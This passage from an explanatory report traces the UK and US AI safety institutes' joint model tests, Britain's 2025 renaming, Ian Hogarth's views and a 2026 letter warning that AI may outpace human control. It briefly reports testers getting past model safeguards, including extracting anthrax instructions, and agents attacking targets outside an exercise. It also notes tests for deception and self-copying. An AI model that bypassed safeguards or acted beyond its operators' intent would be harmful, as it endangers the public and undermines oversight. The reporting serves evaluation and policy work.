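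The testing was only partly joint, and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts the word in quotation marks. Each institute ran its own tests on its own tasks, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. Staff first tried their tests on a separate set of practice tasks, fixed any faults that might hold the model back, and then ran the full set. In the cyber tests, a model had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success to solve it.

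The main results come from *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the American institute. "Best rival" in the table means the best of the older models that the institutes tested for comparison.

| Test | Run by | New Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
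|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine learning model | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. On the 40 public challenges, the standard error was 8 percentage points for o1's score and 7.6 for its best rival's, so the averages alone do not show which model was better. Comparing results task by task is more informative, because o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of the others solved.

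The British staff also examined some of Sonnet's failures by hand. In one apprentice-level task, they gave the model the correct strategy and part of the code, and it still could not write a working attack. Both institutes regularly got past Sonnet's safeguards, but they did not report a safeguards test for o1. In biology, the Americans found that Sonnet did better than human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools, but fell well short of them on several other types of questions. The British institute withheld its biology findings for both models.

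In the full report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against treating the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. Their time was limited, and users would probably find ways to get more out of the model. They had also tuned their agents to Sonnet, which could have put its rivals at a disadvantage. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their agents to compensate, but a better-adjusted version might have scored higher.

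The two reports also show that results are hard to compare even within one institution. In November the British institute reported that the new Sonnet solved 36% of 14 apprentice-level tasks, or five tasks. In December, in the report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave the same Sonnet 46% of 13 tasks, or six. Solving one more task in a set with one fewer raised the score by ten points. They also gave o1's score at this level as 46% in one place and 36% in another. No whole number of tasks out of 13 gives 36%, so at least one of these numbers is probably a mistake.

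The institutes used different tasks, so neither exercise could show whether a British and an American team would get the same score on the same test. The exercises did give each government a second set of evidence on the same model. They also went beyond the memorandum, which had mentioned only a joint test of a publicly accessible model.

### The partnership since 2025

The US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own. The two bodies continued to cooperate on safeguards work with Anthropic and OpenAI, which UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes. But UK AISI's list of posts includes no joint report on an unreleased model after the one on o1. It published its 2026 cyber results for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without CAISI.

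The British institute also has a much larger annual budget, roughly nine times what CAISI was due to receive in 2026, at the exchange rate The New York Times used. But CAISI can borrow expertise. The National Security Agency and three other federal bodies helped the American institute with the o1 test.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to The News International's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns just 3 months after appoinment* (2026). Arvind Raman, who ran the Commerce office that oversees CAISI, took over temporarily.

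Days later, on 23 July, the two bodies published their most recent documented joint test. It covered Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had released it a week earlier and planned to let anyone download it. This time they presented a single set of results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated corporate attack that the institute had used on Mythos Preview, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers called the results preliminary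 because Moonshot's hosting of the model had limited which tests they could run.

Kimi K3 was already public, so this was much closer to the exercise the memorandum had described in 2024. It also needed no permission from the White House. Two months later, the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from the British institute. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

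The administration dropped the request in October, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted as a softer stance on international safety work. While the request stood, Britain had little in the memorandum to appeal to, because the published terms do not promise access to unreleased models.

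## The change of name in 2025 and Hogarth's account of the institute's direction

Britain renamed its institute two months after the joint report on o1. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. Kyle spoke of the decision as his own. Hogarth contributed two sentences to the press release, and in one he claimed that the institute had focused on security from the start.

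### What Kyle announced

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle gave two main reasons for the change. He said the new name brought the institute into line with what most people would expect it to do, and that work on security would also help the economy, because businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it. His examples of the danger were crimes already being committed, such as the theft of $25 million by attackers who used live deepfakes to pose as bank officials on a video call.

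The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as risks, all of which involve a person who wants to do harm. In Munich, Kyle said the institute's scientists also wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". He cited a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute had provided the secretariat for the report's interim version.

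Kyle ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. "They are not politicians – nor should they be," he said of the staff. In a letter to Onwurah on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that organisations adopt AI safely). Burnham has since broken up that department, so the letter is out of date on who does this work.

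The announcement also brought some practical changes.

- A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of its subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.
- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body, would help the institute assess scientific abilities of AI that have both peaceful and harmful uses.
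- The institute would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, and work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research.
- Kyle instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. The results would go to allies but not to the public.

Kyle had mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek earlier in the speech, so he probably had Chinese models in mind when he gave the last instruction. The test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 fits that instruction, except that the British and American testers published their results.

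He also told the companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access". He did not propose giving the institute power to block a release.

### Whether the focus had always been on security

"The Institute's focus from the start has been on security," Hogarth said in the press release. Kyle likewise promised in the release that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on".

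Much of the early record supports them. In September 2023, TIME's *Ian Hogarth* reported that Hogarth would put near-term risks first at the Taskforce. His example was coding tools, which were attracting enormous investment and would also help people develop cyberattacks. He also named biosecurity as a focus. By May 2024 the institute's advisory board included the director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser.

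The lists of subjects are a better test of the institute's direction. The table compares the four areas of testing in Hogarth's *Third progress report* (2024) with the government's account of February 2025 and the research areas on the AI Security Institute's website in June 2026.

| Subject | February 2024 | February 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
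| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Strength of safeguards | Yes | In Kyle's speech | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes | In Kyle's speech and letter | Yes |
| Alignment (making AI behave as intended) | No | No | Yes |
| Effects on users and society | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bias | Not by name | Excluded | Not listed |

The website listed only examples, so a gap in the last column does not mean the institute had stopped that work. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that chemical and biological threats were still among the institute's main subjects.

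Hogarth's claim holds for misuse and safeguards, which were part of the work from the beginning and are plainly matters of security. It holds less clearly for loss of control. In February 2024 he wanted to test whether models could copy themselves, deceive people and create more powerful AI. None of this requires a human attacker, so it counts as security only in the broad sense Kyle used in Munich. In that sense, the claim holds for three of Hogarth's four areas.

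It does not cover the fourth, societal impacts. Hogarth had hired Summerfield to lead that work, which he described as studying how interacting with AI systems affects people and which tasks they use them for. The institute's early experiment on careers advice for teenagers from richer and poorer families tested for bias, which DSIT had listed among the institute's subjects in 2023. But Hogarth did not mention bias when he set out the four areas, so it may already have been a minor concern for him a year before Kyle excluded it.

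Most of the institute's societal work continued after the name change. In 2025 it published a study that found chatbots could change people's political opinions, according to The New York Times. The website's list for June 2026 includes "human influence", which covers how AI could change people's views and reduce their autonomy. That month AISI also released RealityTest, a set of tests in five languages that check whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks.

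Research on control continued too. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the first grant fund under the new name, which offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work that included the oversight and control of AI systems. Kyle's promise that the work would not change was therefore mostly right, though the institute gained a team on crime and stopped working on bias. Hogarth described the change more accurately in his second sentence, where he called the new team and partnerships "the next stage", than in his first.

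### What the critics feared

Some of the trade press expected a much bigger change. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would drop its focus on "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. This was right about bias, but the institute continued to study the risks of AI. It probably never focused on free speech, which Hogarth's 2024 progress reports do not mention.

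*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, makes a more careful case. It distinguishes safety, which concerns harm in general, from security, which usually implies an adversary. Engineers speak of aviation safety when an aircraft might be faulty and of airport security when someone might attack it. The group feared that the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator, which it compared to worrying about who flies an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The institute would then neglect systems that fail by themselves, perhaps after a government or company has put them in charge of a power grid, a water supply or a weapon.

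That was a fair reading of the press release, but the center overlooked Kyle's remarks in Munich about human control. The institute has since addressed most of the objection. By June 2026 it was studying how reliably AI systems behave as intended, how to control those that don't, and how to make society more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI. Some of the center's concern remains, because a model can fail in a water plant through an ordinary mistake, without any hidden aim or attempt to escape control, and it is unclear how much of the institute's research deals with such failures.

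Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, was more worried about the partnership with the defence laboratory. Khlaaf (2025) took it as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. These models have security flaws, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the idea that the institute might investigate such risks, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security that would lead to the systems being declared safe too early. She thought proper evaluation had to be kept separate from partnerships with industry.

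The first part of this criticism fits poorly with the institute's published results, which report major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The institute also does not certify models. The laboratory's stated task was also to assess what AI could do in science, which is different from approving a model for military use. Khlaaf's point about industry is harder to dismiss. The government announced its agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name, and the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests.

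In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle in effect answered the charge that the institute had narrowed its focus, though he named neither group. He repeated the warning about risks from the models themselves and said who would handle bias. He did not address whether partnerships with companies could compromise the institute's judgement.

### From "God-like AI" to the government's position

Hogarth had written much more starkly about AI before he entered government. In a Financial Times essay in April 2023, he warned that "God-like AI", artificial general intelligence so capable that people could neither understand nor control it, could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarises his proposals that companies slow the race and cooperate, spend more on alignment research and accept some form of government oversight.

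In the essay, Hogarth distinguished the harm AI was already doing to particular groups, which seems to include bias, from a catastrophe that could quickly affect every living thing. He illustrated the catastrophe with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. The designers rule out toxic by-products and harm to fish. The system finds a catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen and people slowly suffocate. Nobody in the story has bad intentions, so it is about safety as the Center for AI Policy later used the word.

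Hogarth was still making this argument in May 2023, a month before he went to work for the government. Novara Media's *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think. Aaron Meets Ian Hogarth* (2023) presents a machine able to increase its own intelligence as his grave concern, which political elites had so far ignored.

By September he was telling TIME that the Taskforce would concentrate on near-term risks. He thought a small public body could contribute to safety research because such research needed much less capital than building frontier models. Britain could not compete in building them when "people are spending $100 million just on a single training run". Near-term risks were also easier to test, because researchers could try an existing model on a cyber task but could not examine a superintelligence that did not yet exist. His focus on near-term risks is therefore weak evidence that he had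 stopped worrying about longer-term ones, and five months later his testing plan included self-copying and the creation of more powerful AI.

In May 2024, Hogarth wrote in the institute's fourth progress report that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation". He noted that Britain had not introduced new legislation and was publishing its early thinking in white papers. The sentence about regulation contrasts most sharply with the essay and, taken alone, looks like a retreat by someone who had called for a slower race.

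In 2024 Hogarth set out an objection to laws that came too early or reached too far. He listed it among the "core tenets" of a strategy that he said Sunak and Donelan were driving, and did not offer it as a personal opinion. The objection is logically compatible with his 2023 call for companies to slow down and accept oversight, because it leaves room for a narrow law at the right time. There is still some tension between the two positions, because anyone who wants a slower race must think that some loss of speed is worthwhile, and Hogarth did not mention this in 2024.

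His change of role is enough to explain the difference. Ministers had appointed him, and he was writing on behalf of a body that DSIT had said would not determine regulation. He may also have changed his mind, perhaps because of what he learned in government, but the progress report can't show this because he was describing other people's policy. It also doesn't show whether he argued privately for tougher rules. His remark to The New York Times in May 2026 that "the government has a role to play" doesn't settle the matter, since supporters and opponents of new legislation could both agree with it.

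### His forecast about agents

Hogarth gave his own expectations in the same report, under the heading "What's next? Maybe agents". Most concerns at the time were about models that gave sensitive knowledge to people with bad intentions, like a more advanced and uncensored search engine. He thought agents might change the kind of risk, because they could help such people act in the world with a speed, scale or competence previously out of reach. He was particularly interested in cybercrime and in chemical and biological weapons.

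He hedged this forecast heavily, saying that the field was moving so fast that it was "hard to predict", that there was only "a possibility" that the next models would make agents truly capable, and that he was uncertain what they would be able to do by the end of 2025. A forecast this cautious could hardly have been wrong. He also knew that the big developers were starting to work on agents directly, which was a good clue.

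Events have supported Hogarth's prediction about cyberattacks, though progress took a while to show. Nine months after his report, Kyle still spoke in Munich of only "glimmers" of agents that acted by themselves. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. The institute's preparation was of more practical value than the prediction. Hogarth had written in 2024 that his teams were building tasks of this kind to track whether AI could help carry out a crime from beginning to end. The staff had also been improving their own agents, and had reached the top three on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants.

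The evidence about real criminals is thinner. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The Prime Minister's Office said the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although the investigation was still under way. Burnham did not give the number of attacks, and organisations may have become better at noticing and reporting the use of AI. "AI-assisted" could also include attacks in which someone asked a chatbot for a few lines of code. The reports are consistent with Hogarth's forecast, but they don't show that agents carried out the attacks.

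Hogarth thought agents might create risks beyond that of models giving away dangerous knowledge, but in biology the older risk still seems better documented. In May 2026 The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts use thousands of automated prompts to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax.

Hogarth's forecast left out agents that do harm without being asked to. In May 2024 he wrote about agents as tools for malicious people. In the incident of July 2026, the institute's own staff were running the agents and did not want them to attack anyone outside the exercise. Hogarth had come closer to anticipating this in February 2024, when his list of tests referred to deception and self-copying.

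### The directors' letter of November 2026

The institute most recently stated its concerns in the letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026. Hogarth did not sign it, so it is evidence of the institute's current position, not of his views.

Burnham read two passages to the MPs the next day. In the first, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops stronger AI without human involvement. In the second, they said they believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI might outpace people's efforts to supervise and restrain it, and that significant harm could follow. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,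 calls for global action* (2026) quotes a third passage, in which they said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

The newspaper also attributed to the letter the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript Burnham says this himself after finishing the first quotation. This matters because the directors were more guarded than the prime minister in the passages he read out. They stressed twice how uncertain they were, while Burnham called the situation a "dangerous tipping point".

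All three passages are about control, and the danger they describe can arise without a criminal or a hostile state. It is very different from the weapons, hacking, fraud and child abuse listed in the press release of February 2025. It is close to the risk that Kyle added in his speech, and to what worried Hogarth in the spring of 2023, before he had any part in the institute.

Burnham responded with four principles that he wants the G20 countries to agree on during Britain's presidency in 2027. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, who Burnham suggested might work inside the AI companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Burnham also offered the institute's help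 to other countries, so its staff may soon test frontier models for governments that can't do so themselves.
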